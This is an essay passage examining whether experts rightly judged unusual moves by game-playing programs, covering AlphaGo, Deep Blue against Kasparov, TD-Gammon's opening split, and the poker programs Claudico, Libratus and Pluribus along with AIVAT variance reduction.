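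DeepMind and Google described AlphaGo's early play in game 5 differently on the same day. Hassabis tweeted about the "initial big mistake", as Fortune (2016) reported. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said that an early move had looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". Google gave no analysis to support this suggestion. Its account of game 4, which AlphaGo lost, had simply repeated the commentators' judgement that move 79 was a mistake. Google seems to have judged the odd move in game 5 more kindly because AlphaGo won.

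In a later, more exact verdict, Fan calls AlphaGo's choice foolish for a player looking for the best move, and says AlphaGo may have missed a chance to secure the win. But he doesn't think White was behind afterwards. AlphaGo's next move, 60, would have failed earlier in the game because Black had a refutation, but that refutation would now let White bring the dead stones back to life. By move 68 White had made a large profit at the bottom, shut Black into the corner and built a strong wall facing the centre.

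Fan also found that the win rate had "barely changed at all" when the group died, and took this as a sign that AlphaGo was not confused in the way it had been in game 4. That inference is weak because the win rate had also held up after the mistake in game 4. And if AlphaGo missed that connecting would have decided the game, its estimate before move 58 was too low, so losing that chance gave no reason to lower it.

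The rest of the game is better evidence. AlphaGo's win rate rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. It didn't collapse as it had in game 4, and Lee resigned after 280 moves. But the win doesn't show that AlphaGo was right to lose the group, because Lee's own play contributed to the result. Fan thinks Lee's unexpected gain made him too cautious at move 79, where he secured his invading stones instead of running into the centre. In AlphaGo's analysis, running was the better choice and the outcome was still uncertain.

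Move 58 may not have been a mistake by the perfect-play definition, if White was winning both before and after it. Judged by winning chances, it almost certainly was a mistake, because strong players could see a better move. AlphaGo made good use of the stones it sacrificed, but it had not needed to lose them, so Fan's analysis gives little support to Google's idea that the sacrifice was a creative discovery.

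Silver recalled that during game 5 the DeepMind team was convinced AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion, and accepted only in the last few moves that its favourable estimates were right. He concluded that designers should trust a system once its judgment is better than theirs. In game 4, two days earlier, following that rule would have meant trusting AlphaGo's mistaken estimate at move 79 that it had a 70% chance of winning.

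### Giving away points while ahead

AlphaGo could also lose points without reducing its chance of winning, since its reward did not depend on the margin of victory. Commentators on game 2 had noticed seemingly bad moves that gave up points, and Irpan (2016), who says he knows nothing about Go, attributed them to this reward.

Suppose that AlphaGo has White, leads by 10.5 points near the end, and faces a tricky invasion. It has three replies.

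| Reply | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Margin if it loses | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 97% | 10.5 | −19.5 | 9.6 |
| Concede 6 points | 99% | 4.5 | −1.5 | 4.4 |
| Concede 8 points | 99% | 2.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The average margin from resisting is 0.97 × 10.5 − 0.03 × 19.5 = 9.6 points, so a player who wants the largest margin resists. AlphaGo would concede instead, because this raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. So far it is giving up points for safety, as a careful human would.

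In the last two rows, by contrast, conceding 8 points is no safer than conceding 6. A human would keep the extra 2 points out of habit, but AlphaGo rates the two replies equally, so a trivial difference in its estimates or visit counts decides between them. Some of its slack moves therefore gave up points for no benefit, because its reward did not penalize the loss.

Ignoring the margin of victory is harmless only if the program's evaluation is right. A miscalculated exchange that a ten-point lead would survive can lose the game when the lead is half a point. An observer could have excused K10 in game 4 as a slack move by a program that was ahead, and AlphaGo's estimated 70% chance of winning would have seemed to support that view.

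A later version of AlphaGo played slackly, but harmlessly, against a team of five leading professionals in Wuzhen, China, on 26 May 2017. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might gain a point or two. According to an online collection of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo games, the program gave them far more than that, and the collection describes the reaction as "facepalm". AlphaGo was so far ahead that the lost points made no difference, and the team resigned after 254 moves.

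## Deep Blue against Kasparov in 1997

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. IBM's team then doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions a second and hired Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), to work on its chess knowledge. Deep Blue won the rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, by 3½–2½. Kasparov had to judge the machine's moves during play, so a misjudgement could lose him points as well as embarrass him.

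Each move is written as a letter for the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight and no letter for a pawn) followed by the square it moves to. An x marks a capture, a + marks a check, and three dots mark a move by Black.

### The rook move in game 1

By move 44 of game 1, Kasparov, playing White, had two pawns side by side close to promotion, and Deep Blue was losing. It could have prolonged the game with a check, 44...Rf5+. Instead it played 44...Rd1, which did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them and the Deep Blue team resigned.

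Two of the machine's builders attribute the move to a bug. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, describes the bug in *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted at length in Hyatt's forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* It affected time control and had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game. According to Hsu, Deep Blue was going to play 44...Rf5+, and a colleague fixed the bug that night. Murray Campbell gave a similar account to Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, saying that the program was calculating a move that would have held out longer but switched at the last second.

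Retellings often add that a fail-safe took over when Deep Blue could not find a desirable move. This version appears in *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, but it is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Hsu and Campbell, who both say the program already had a better move.

The bug may not have changed the result. The grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes, reprinted in Friedel's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014), show White winning after 44...Rf5+ 45.Ke3. If Nunn is right, the position was already lost, so 44...Rd1 was not a mistake by the perfect-play definition. It was still a bad practical choice, because 44...Rf5+ would have given Kasparov a chance to go wrong. After 45.Kg3, for instance, Black's rooks could soon have threatened mate. A Stockfish 14.1 analysis posted in Corbit's forum thread *Deep Blue* lists the machine's errors in this game at moves 22, 34 and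 36, but not at move 44.

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver drew on an interview with Campbell to argue that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence, and that this led him to lose game 2. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He theorized that Kasparov came to overrate the machine, but said he didn't know whether this was true. Kasparov replied through his aide Mig Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play.

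Neither Campbell nor Kasparov is an ideal witness, since Campbell was repeating hearsay about the other camp and Kasparov was responding, many years later, to a suggestion that a software fault had fooled him. Reports from the time give the theory little support. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes Kasparov as exuberant after game 1, satisfied that the machine had played just as he expected. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*, written from Kasparov's side, also describes the usual computer play, good at tactics, greedy for material and poor at long-term planning. Kasparov then prepared traps for game 2 that relied on this greed.

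This evidence doesn't rule out a narrower version of the theory, in which 44...Rd1 convinced Kasparov that Deep Blue calculated extraordinarily far ahead. He could have believed that and still thought the computer greedy. But nobody has shown that the move gave him that belief.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. Another contributor to the thread said Hyatt had suggested that 44...Rd1 might be the best move Deep Blue could see, which would have implied an extremely deep search. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after looking again at Hsu's book, which he had proofread in manuscript.

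### The pawns Deep Blue did not take

Deep Blue played White in game 2. The diagram shows the position before its 36th move, with White's pieces in capitals, Black's in lowercase, and P or p for a pawn.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | r | · | r | · | q | · | k | · |
| **7** | · | · | · | · | · | · | p | · |
| **6** | p | · | · | b | · | p | · | p |
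| **5** | · | p | · | P | p | P | · | · |
| **4** | P | P | p | · | · | · | · | · |
| **3** | · | · | P | · | · | · | · | P |
| **2** | R | · | B | · | · | Q | P | · |
| **1** | R | · | · | · | · | · | K | · |

Black's pawns on a6 and b5 are weak, and White's queen can attack both from b6. Hartston (1997) reported in the newspaper column *Chess* that grandmasters in the audience predicted 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4. White is then two pawns ahead, but Black's pieces have become more active. The pawn's advance to e4 has cleared e5 for the black queen, which can join the bishop on d6 in aiming at White's king. The pawn may also advance to e3.

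Deep Blue played 36.axb5 axb5 37.Be4 instead. The bishop blocks the e5 pawn, and Black has no other way to become active. According to Nunn, Black's bishop then has to stay on d6 to block White's d-pawn, and Black can't keep it there and also defend b5. White has plenty of time to bring the queen and rook in along the open a-file.

Nobody seems to have called these moves errors. Hartston praised the whole game as "a masterpiece of subtlety", and Kasparov wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". The experts recognized that the moves were good but misjudged what a machine could do.

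According to Deep Blue's log for move 37, which Hyatt posted, the program searched the position to increasing depth and preferred Qb6 at depths 9 and 10. After 33 seconds, it scored that move at 55 on its own scale. At depth 11 it found better replies for Black, and the score dropped to 32. Be4 scored 37, and Deep Blue played it after 3 minutes and 19 seconds. With only half a minute to think, it would have played Qb6. Its initial preference for the queen move also makes it doubtful that 36.axb5 and 37.Be4 belonged to a single plan.

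Later chess engines have mostly come to choose the same moves as Deep Blue. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, could not get two leading engines of the day to play 36.axb5. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that three newer engines all played it.

| Program | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz 9, after one day | 36 | Did not choose axb5 |
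| Deep Shredder 9, after two days | 36 | Did not choose axb5 |
| Komodo 8, Stockfish 6, Houdini 4 | 36 | All chose axb5 |
| Rebel 8, released in 1996 | 37 | Chose Be4 after an hour in an emulator |
| Fritz 5.32 | 37 | Did not find Be4 |
| Crafty, on old hardware | 37 | Dropped Qb6 after six seconds, then chose Be4 |
| Stockfish 14.1 | 37 | Be4 +2.28 pawns, Qb6 +0.64 |

The evidence is much stronger for move 37 than for move 36. Stockfish 14.1 rates 37.Be4 more than a pawn and a half above the queen move. At move 36, Komodo also evaluates the position after 36.Qb6 Rd8 as strongly favouring White, if White continues with 37.Be4. Even 37.axb5 Rab8 is good for White if the queen then goes to c6. Only taking the pawn with 38.Qxa6 lets Black recover. The predicted 36.Qb6 was therefore a good move, and the error in the spectators' expected line came two moves later.

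### Why Kasparov suspected human help

Kasparov had offered the pawns as bait. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought he had computers figured out, set traps for them, and expected Deep Blue to fall for this one too. When it did not, he no longer knew what kind of opponent he was facing.

Kasparov made his suspicion public after game 3, when he suggested to the audience that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he said he knew how computers played, and that only the best players in the world could find Be4. Yet the same machine had missed what he called an easy draw at the end of the game. Both would make sense if a strong player had helped the machine find Be4 but had not helped it at the end.

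His team had noticed other inconsistencies. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that Deep Blue usually spent three or four minutes on a move but took fifteen on move 35. They also thought it had played in a different style from the day before. But they considered innocent explanations too, such as IBM adjusting the program between games or hiding its strength in game 1.

Search depth explains both facts that puzzled Kasparov. As Schaeffer and Plaat explain, Deep Blue searched deeply enough to see the drawbacks of Qb6, but the draw lay a few moves beyond its search. A human who finds Be4 by understanding the position might be expected to notice the draw as well, but whether Deep Blue found each one depended on how many moves ahead it had to look.

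Kasparov's comparison was also too narrow, because he inferred what computers in general could do from the programs he knew. The version of Fritz in the table did try to win the pawns, but Rebel 8, which was already on sale, could find Be4. It took an hour in an emulator, and nobody has worked out how long it would have taken on a 1996 computer.

IBM eventually published the machine's logs, but these could not convince anyone who distrusted IBM. More persuasive evidence came later, when unrelated programs on ordinary computers chose the same moves. This removes the reason for thinking that somebody must have intervened, though it doesn't prove that nobody did. Kasparov accepted as much in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), writing, "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology."

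### Resigning a position that may have been drawn

Game 2 ended when Deep Blue played 45.Ra6, attacking the black queen, and Kasparov resigned.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | · | r | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **7** | · | · | · | · | · | k | p | · |
| **6** | R | q | Q | b | · | p | · | p |
| **5** | · | p | · | P | p | P | · | · |
| **4** | · | P | p | · | B | · | · | · |
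| **3** | · | · | P | · | · | · | · | P |
| **2** | · | · | · | · | · | · | P | · |
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · | K | · | · |

The obvious reply, exchanging queens, loses. Hartston, writing before anyone had announced the alternative, called Black "totally helpless". Within hours, chess players on the internet had found 45...Qe3, which abandons the bishop on d6 and attacks White's bishop on e4. After 46.Qxd6 Re8, White is a bishop ahead but has an exposed king. If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, Black draws by perpetual check with 47...Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+.

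White can try 47.h4 to let the king escape up the board through g3 and g4. Black then has to find 47...h5, which guards g4. In Nunn's analysis, 48.Bf3 Qc1+ 49.Kf2 Qd2+ 50.Be2 Qf4+ is also a draw. The Independent's *Chess* reported that IBM's C.J. Tan came on stage during game 3 to announce that the team had fed 45...Qe3 to Deep Blue, and that after several minutes it had evaluated the position as a draw.

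Kasparov's team waited to tell him until lunch the day after the game, when he had drunk a glass of wine. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes and then admitted that he had missed it.

The draw is less certain than most retellings suggest. Hyatt recalled in Corbit's thread that several people had run their computers all night in 1997, and that at least two programs had found a draw. Another contributor, Uri Blass, objected that these programs had treated equal material as an equal position. He proposed 47.Qc7+ Re7 48.Qc6 and believed that White keeps an advantage there, with no forced draw. The Stockfish 14.1 figures in the same thread are for move 37, so they don't bear on this. In Soares's thread *Deep Blue blunder*, the participants used Rybka 3, a later engine, and accepted that 45.Ra6 allowed a draw. They debated whether 45.Qd7+ would have won instead, but could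 not decide even after overnight runs. Analysts and engines give the draw good support, but it remains unproven, and the position has 20 pieces, far too many for endgame tablebases.

If the position was drawn, Deep Blue had made a real mistake shortly before. Nunn blames 44.Kf1 and gives a win after 44.Kh1. Experts had thought all along that the machine was winning easily. Kasparov missed the error too, and nobody seems to have commented on it until the drawing line became known.

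Greengard thought Kasparov resigned because he trusted Deep Blue's calculation. Against a human, Greengard said, Kasparov would have tried the queen move in case his opponent had miscalculated, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". *CHESS*, another column in The Independent, described him as too demoralised to see the draw. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit a player who had been under pressure for most of the game.

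Kasparov took Deep Blue's choice of 45.Ra6 as evidence that the drawing line did not work, but Deep Blue had chosen the move without calculating as far as the draw. Nunn's line after 47.h4 runs for eleven half-moves beyond 45.Ra6 without any position repeating, and a search that stops before the repetition shows White a bishop ahead.

He also had nothing to gain by resigning, since at worst 45...Qe3 would have lost a game he was about to lose anyway. By the perfect-play definition, his resignation was a mistake only if the position was drawn, but in terms of winning and drawing chances it was a mistake either way. He probably lost half a point by resigning. If he had drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

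The other games might well have gone differently, however. Kasparov wrote that game 2 had left a scar in his memory and kept him from concentrating fully afterwards. In game 6 he lost in 19 moves after 7...h6, which allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov later said he had played 7...h6 on purpose, expecting the machine to retreat because computers did not give up a piece without a concrete return. Deep Blue took the pawn on e6 immediately, and Kasparov concluded that its team had stored the move in advance. If his account is right, relying on the machine's limitations hurt him in game 6, just as crediting it with too much ability had hurt him in game 2.

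### Moves the builders took for bugs

In game 5, Deep Blue came closest to playing a sound move that grandmasters rejected as plainly as some rejected AlphaGo's shoulder hit. Kasparov's pawn was advancing towards promotion, and many people, including several well-known grandmasters, expected him to win. Instead of stopping the pawn, Deep Blue moved its king towards Kasparov's. Kasparov agreed to a draw after 49...Kb4 because promoting the pawn would not have saved him from perpetual check. Deep Blue had overlooked a perpetual check in game 2, but this one was close enough for its search to find. The moves amazed spectators, but the sequence leading to the draw settled their doubts within minutes.

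The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) provides better testimony, from the months before the match. Campbell recalls many times when a move upset the team and they assumed it was a bug, then found after a long investigation that every other move lost or made the position much worse. Benjamin sent notes almost daily about moves he considered stupid. Sometimes the search or the evaluation was at fault, but sometimes the grandmaster was wrong. Campbell says that by the end, a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug".

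His explanation is that strong players don't examine most of the legal moves, because they know at once from experience that these make no sense. This filter is very reliable, but it occasionally removes a good move. A program that examines every move doesn't rule out good ones this way. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists among the strengths of computers in the 1990s their ability to play unorthodox moves that looked weak at first and turned out to be strong.

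Campbell was describing his own program, and he gave no count of how often the team's suspicions were wrong. He also said his rule applied once the team had debugged the program, but 44...Rd1 came from a bug they had known about for over a month. An observer who assumed that strange moves were good would have misjudged that move. Campbell also said in the interview that a searching program with terrible faults in its code still tends to play reasonable chess, so good play is weak evidence that a program has no bugs.

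### A match between near equals

Deep Blue was roughly a match for the world champion, but it wasn't clearly superhuman. It won two of the six games, lost one and drew three, finishing half a point above an even score. If two equal players draw half their games, the standard error of a player's six-game total is about 0.87 points, so half a point is no evidence that either side was stronger.

The games don't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player either. It won one game from a possibly drawn position and another after Kasparov blundered in the opening, and Kasparov missed at least one win in game 4. Schaeffer wrote that month for the University of Alberta (1997) that Kasparov had had most of the winning chances. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, writes in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he is convinced Kasparov was still much the stronger player. He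 went through the games with Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match planned for 2001. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when deep calculation was needed, and usually did slightly better on positional moves. Kramnik thinks humans still had chances against computers until about 2010.

Kasparov's resignation is therefore limited evidence about superhuman play. He deferred to an opponent no better than he was, on a question he could have examined himself. Deep Blue calculated short sequences better than any person, but the drawing line was long, and he had no good reason to trust the machine's judgement of it over his own. A player facing a much stronger engine has more reason to defer, although such an engine can also be wrong, as AlphaGo confidently was in game 4. The grandmasters who doubted a move by Deep Blue were also judging a player of about Kasparov's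 strength, so their objections deserved more weight than the same objections would against a modern engine.

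## Backgammon and poker: unorthodox plays in games of chance

Later chess programs could test Deep Blue's 37.Be4 by analysing the position again, because chess involves no luck. In backgammon and poker, one roll or card can make a good play lose or a bad one win, so the result of a game doesn't show whether an expert was right to object to a play.

### How little one game shows

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces. A player can hit an opposing checker that is alone on a space, which sends it back to the start. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins one point, or two for a gammon, when the opponent has not taken any off. Players also call the spaces points, so "the 5 point" is a place on the board. They can raise the stakes during the game with a doubling cube.

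A play's equity is the average number of points it wins over all the dice rolls that might follow. Two good opening plays may differ by only a few hundredths of a point, while single results vary far more. The program eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 5 away* gives the frequency of wins and gammons after an opening play, and these imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points per game, ignoring the doubling cube. If someone plays n games with each of two plays, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

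1.4 × √(2/n).

For a difference of 0.025 points between two plays to reach two standard errors, each play needs about 25,000 games. A player opens with a 2-1 in one game out of 30, so collecting those 50,000 examples at the table would take 1.5 million games. A computer rollout instead starts every game from the position in question.

Luck affects the results of matches between programs and people just as much. The backgammon program BKG beat the world champion in a short match in 1979. Yet Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that it would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players.

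### How TD-Gammon learned

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. Each turn in backgammon offers 21 possible dice combinations with about 20 legal plays for each, so a program can't look far ahead and has to judge positions well. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*.

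TD-Gammon's neural network takes a position and estimates how likely each side is to win a single game or a gammon. During training the network chose the plays for both sides. After each play, the training procedure compared the new estimate with the one before and changed the network's weights, w, by

α (Y₍t+1₎ − Y₍t₎) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y₍k₎, summed over k from 1 to t.

Y₍t₎ is the estimate at step t, α is a small constant that limits each change, and ∇Y₍k₎ measures how each weight affected the estimate at step k. The constant λ controls how strongly the correction affects the ratings of earlier positions. For example, if the estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 45% after one exchange, the network will rate the earlier position somewhat lower in future. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so every correction ultimately depends on who won.

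TD-Gammon's network began with random weights and played so badly that games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version whose only input was the position of the checkers was about as strong as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added inputs that encoded expert concepts, which made the network much stronger. TD-Gammon thus used some human knowledge, but it never learned to copy human plays.

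TD-Gammon lost 13 points in 51 games against leading players in 1991, 7 points in 38 games in 1992, and 1 point in a later 40-game session against Robertie. With a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points per game, the 13-point loss is at most about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Robertie concluded that the latest version was extremely close to the best humans, based as much on his study of its plays as on the score.

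### Slot or split

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the 1 of an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called the slot. A second checker on the 5 point would make it a strong block, but until then 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the lone checker.

TD-Gammon preferred the split, which uses the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23. The guide *Backgammon Openings* explains that splitting improves the chance of securing a safe foothold on the opponent's side and makes it riskier for the opponent to slot. It adds that the start of the game is the safest time to split, because the opponent is unlikely to attack so deep in their own territory.

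In 1992, Robertie published an article about TD-Gammon in *Inside Backgammon* that included a rollout by the program in which the split did better than the slot. A few top players tried the split and did notably well in some tournaments, and other players followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments. The tournament results may have persuaded people, but the rollout was much better evidence, because a handful of tournaments is a tiny sample.

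*Backgammon Openings* lists both the slot and the split for an opening 2-1. In 2012, eXtreme Gammon rolled out that opening 46,656 times for a match in which one player needed five more points and the other three. The split came second, 0.025 points behind the best play, with a margin of error of 0.0025. The near-unanimous switch from the slot to the split in the 1990s may have gone too far, at least for a 2-1.

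### Can a program check its own plays?

TD-Gammon favoured the split and also played out the games in Robertie's rollout, so any bias against the slot could have affected both.

Tesauro acknowledged the general problem but thought it minor in practice. Experts had already found that a commercial program of intermediate strength gave reliable rollouts for most ordinary positions, though its rollouts were less reliable for doubling decisions. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the gap between many plays. But two plays from the same position lead to similar positions, and the network tends to misjudge both by about the same amount. If the true equities are 0.10 and 0.07 and the network overestimates both by 0.12, it still ranks them correctly. Similar errors by both sides in a rollout should also partly cancel, though they may not when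 one play leads to a kind of game that the program plays especially badly.

Stronger programs provide another check. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* revisits a backgammon book whose verdicts came from rollouts by Jellyfish, the strongest program of its day. Jellyfish was clearly weaker than three newer programs in a 2007 contest, and eXtreme Gammon was the strongest in a 2010 comparison. But all of these programs use the same neural-network approach, so they may share some errors.

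A larger difference between two plays is easier to establish. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4. He hit a checker with two of his fours and used the other two to move two checkers from his 11 point to his 7 point. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon later chose the same hit but used the other fours to move two rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Players would traditionally have rejected this move because it gives up what they considered a better defensive position. In an extensive rollout, the program's choice was nearly a tenth of a point better, and most experts accepted the result. By the formula above, about 1,600 games with each play are enough to detect a difference that large.

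Experts still found real errors in TD-Gammon's play. Robertie saw minor ones in its endgames and doubling decisions. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, rolled out the difficult decisions from dozens of its games and wrote that its positional judgment was "far better than mine". But he thought a human could often do better where exact calculation mattered, such as when bringing checkers home while the opponent still had checkers there. An objection to one of TD-Gammon's endgame plays was therefore more likely to be right than an objection to its choice between a bold and a safe play.

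### Claudico's enormous bets

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up as many as five shared cards in stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player wins the pot by holding the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else folds. In the no-limit form, players can bet up to all their remaining chips. The big blind is a forced opening bet, and researchers report average winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

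| Program | Match | Hands | Average result | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | One opponent at a time, four professionals | 80,000 | −92 mbb | Significant at 90%, not 95% |
| Libratus, 2017 | One opponent at a time, four professionals | 120,000 | +147 mbb | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | One copy against five professionals | 10,000 | +48 mbb | p = 0.028 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five copies against one professional | 10,000 | +32 mbb | p = 0.014 |

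Sam Ganzfried, who helped create the poker program Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University, recounts in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that human professionals mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes many times the pot. In one hand that players criticised, it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with almost the worst possible cards.

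The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, which Ganzfried called a relatively decisive win for the humans. That is more reasonable than the description "statistical tie", which appeared in a comment published by Carnegie Mellon University. The lead was not significant at the 95% level, but the best estimate is still that the professionals were stronger. The overall loss is weak evidence about Claudico's huge bets, however. Dong Kim, one of the professionals, told Ganzfried afterwards that the players had analysed those bets and found that Claudico was making money on them.

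The best-supported criticism of Claudico is that it misjudged the size of the pot. Its strategy covered only certain bet sizes, and when an opponent bet some other amount, it chose at random between the nearest sizes it covered. For example, it could treat a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 as no bet one time in six. These errors could add up during a hand. Once, with an ace and a four, Claudico folded after putting in nearly half of its 20,000 chips. Calling would have required about 10,000 more for a final pot of 40,000, so it needed to win only 25% of the time to break even. It would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's pair of nines. Claudico was playing as if it had put in about 7,000 chips, when it had actually put in close to 10,000. Ganzfried reviewed the logs of this hand and a similar one with Doug Polk, another of the professionals. They agreed that both folds were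 reasonable for the pot Claudico had assumed but major mistakes for the real one.

### When is a huge bluff right?

The size of the 19,000-chip bet was not a mistake in itself. Ganzfried illustrates this with a simplified game. Player 1 is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and knows which. The pot contains 1 chip. Player 1 may bet, and Player 2, who can't see the hand, must then call or fold.

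Suppose Player 1 bets 11 chips, roughly the proportion that Claudico bet, and Player 2 knows how often Player 1 bluffs.

| When Player 1 bets 11 | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Only with winning hands | Always fold | 0.50 |
| With all winning hands and 11 out of 12 losing hands | Calling and folding are equally good | 0.96 |
| With every hand | Always call | 0.50 |

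A balanced strategy with bets of only 1 chip would average 0.75, so the larger bet is better. In this game, Player 1 should always bet the whole stack, even if it is a million times the pot. An observer who sees one bluff with a worthless hand can't tell whether it belongs to the strategy that averages 0.96 or the one that averages 0.50, because the difference is in how Player 1 plays other hands, which the observer doesn't see.

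In real poker, it also matters which weak hands a player bluffs with. Suppose the shared cards include three spades. A player with the three of spades and the two of clubs has a terrible hand, but holding a spade makes it less likely that the opponent has the two spades needed for a flush. The opponent is therefore a little more likely to fold than if the player's three were a club. Claudico's method put both hands in the same category and treated them alike.

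Polk considered this a significant weakness. Claudico's team had reached the same conclusion during the match and removed the largest bets. The criticism is correct in theory, since the program was choosing some of the wrong hands. How much this hurt the program's results in practice is less certain, given what Kim said about the profit.

### Libratus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had created Claudico with Ganzfried, designed Libratus to address both weaknesses. The program considered bets of several times the pot, and in the later rounds it recalculated its strategy for the exact bet it faced and treated every possible hand separately. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that, in a small version of poker, a perfect opponent could win up to 1,465 mbb a hand from a program that rounded unfamiliar bets, and 119 from one that recalculated. During the match, Libratus also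 worked out responses overnight to bet sizes its opponents had used often.

Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand over 20 days in January 2017 and beat all four professionals individually. Two of them, Kim and Jason Les, had already faced Claudico's huge bets. The p-value of 0.0002 was calculated as if the hands were independent, which is not quite true because both sides adapted, but Brown and Sandholm still regard the margin as unambiguous. The match shows that a strategy containing oversized bets can beat leading specialists, so the size of those bets alone was never a good reason to call them mistakes, although the result doesn't prove that any particular one was correct.

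### Getting more evidence from each hand

Even Libratus's large margin took 120,000 hands to establish. Claudico's organisers had tried to remove some of the luck by having each deal played twice, with the human and the program swapping cards. A method called AIVAT goes further by estimating how lucky a player was at each step and subtracting that luck from the result.

Suppose the program and an opponent have each bet 100 chips, and the program will win with 75% of the cards that could come next. It gains 50 chips on average, but in any one hand it either wins 100 or loses 100. AIVAT subtracts 50 from the result if a good card comes and adds 150 if a bad one comes, so the program scores +50 either way.

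Poor estimates leave more noise in the result but don't favour either side. Suppose AIVAT's estimates are only +60 for a good card and −60 for a bad one. The average estimate before the card is 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 60 = 30. A win then scores 100 + (30 − 60) = 70, and a loss scores −100 + (30 + 60) = −10. The scores now vary, but their average is still 0.75 × 70 − 0.25 × 10 = 50.

AIVAT makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because the probabilities of those choices are known. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT can also score one hand as an average over all the private cards the program might have held.

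*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) tested its variance-reduction method on a million poker hands between two copies of a program. The method cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds a hand to 4. An edge of a tenth of a big blind a hand would reach two standard errors after about 67,000 hands without AIVAT and about 6,600 with it. Backgammon programs such as GNU Backgammon also use variance reduction in their rollouts.

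### Pluribus and the donk bet

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. Their paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reported that it made donk bets far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by calling to end one betting round and then betting to start the next. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that professionals usually consider this a mistake.

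The evidence that Pluribus beat the professionals depends heavily on the AIVAT correction. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost 70 mbb a hand in the match with five humans at the table, with a standard error of 88. After the correction, the result was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. The first figure is so imprecise that the two are compatible, but only the second supports a claim of superiority. Outsiders can't repeat the full calculation because they don't have Pluribus's probabilities. Kim and Sandholm's best estimate from public information alone was a loss of 22, with a standard error of 75, which is too imprecise to show whether Pluribus was better.

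Kim and Sandholm also found that by choosing AIVAT's estimates after seeing the hands, they could seem to prove that every player in the match had won, and then that every player had lost. Fixing the estimates in advance prevents this abuse. They say the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

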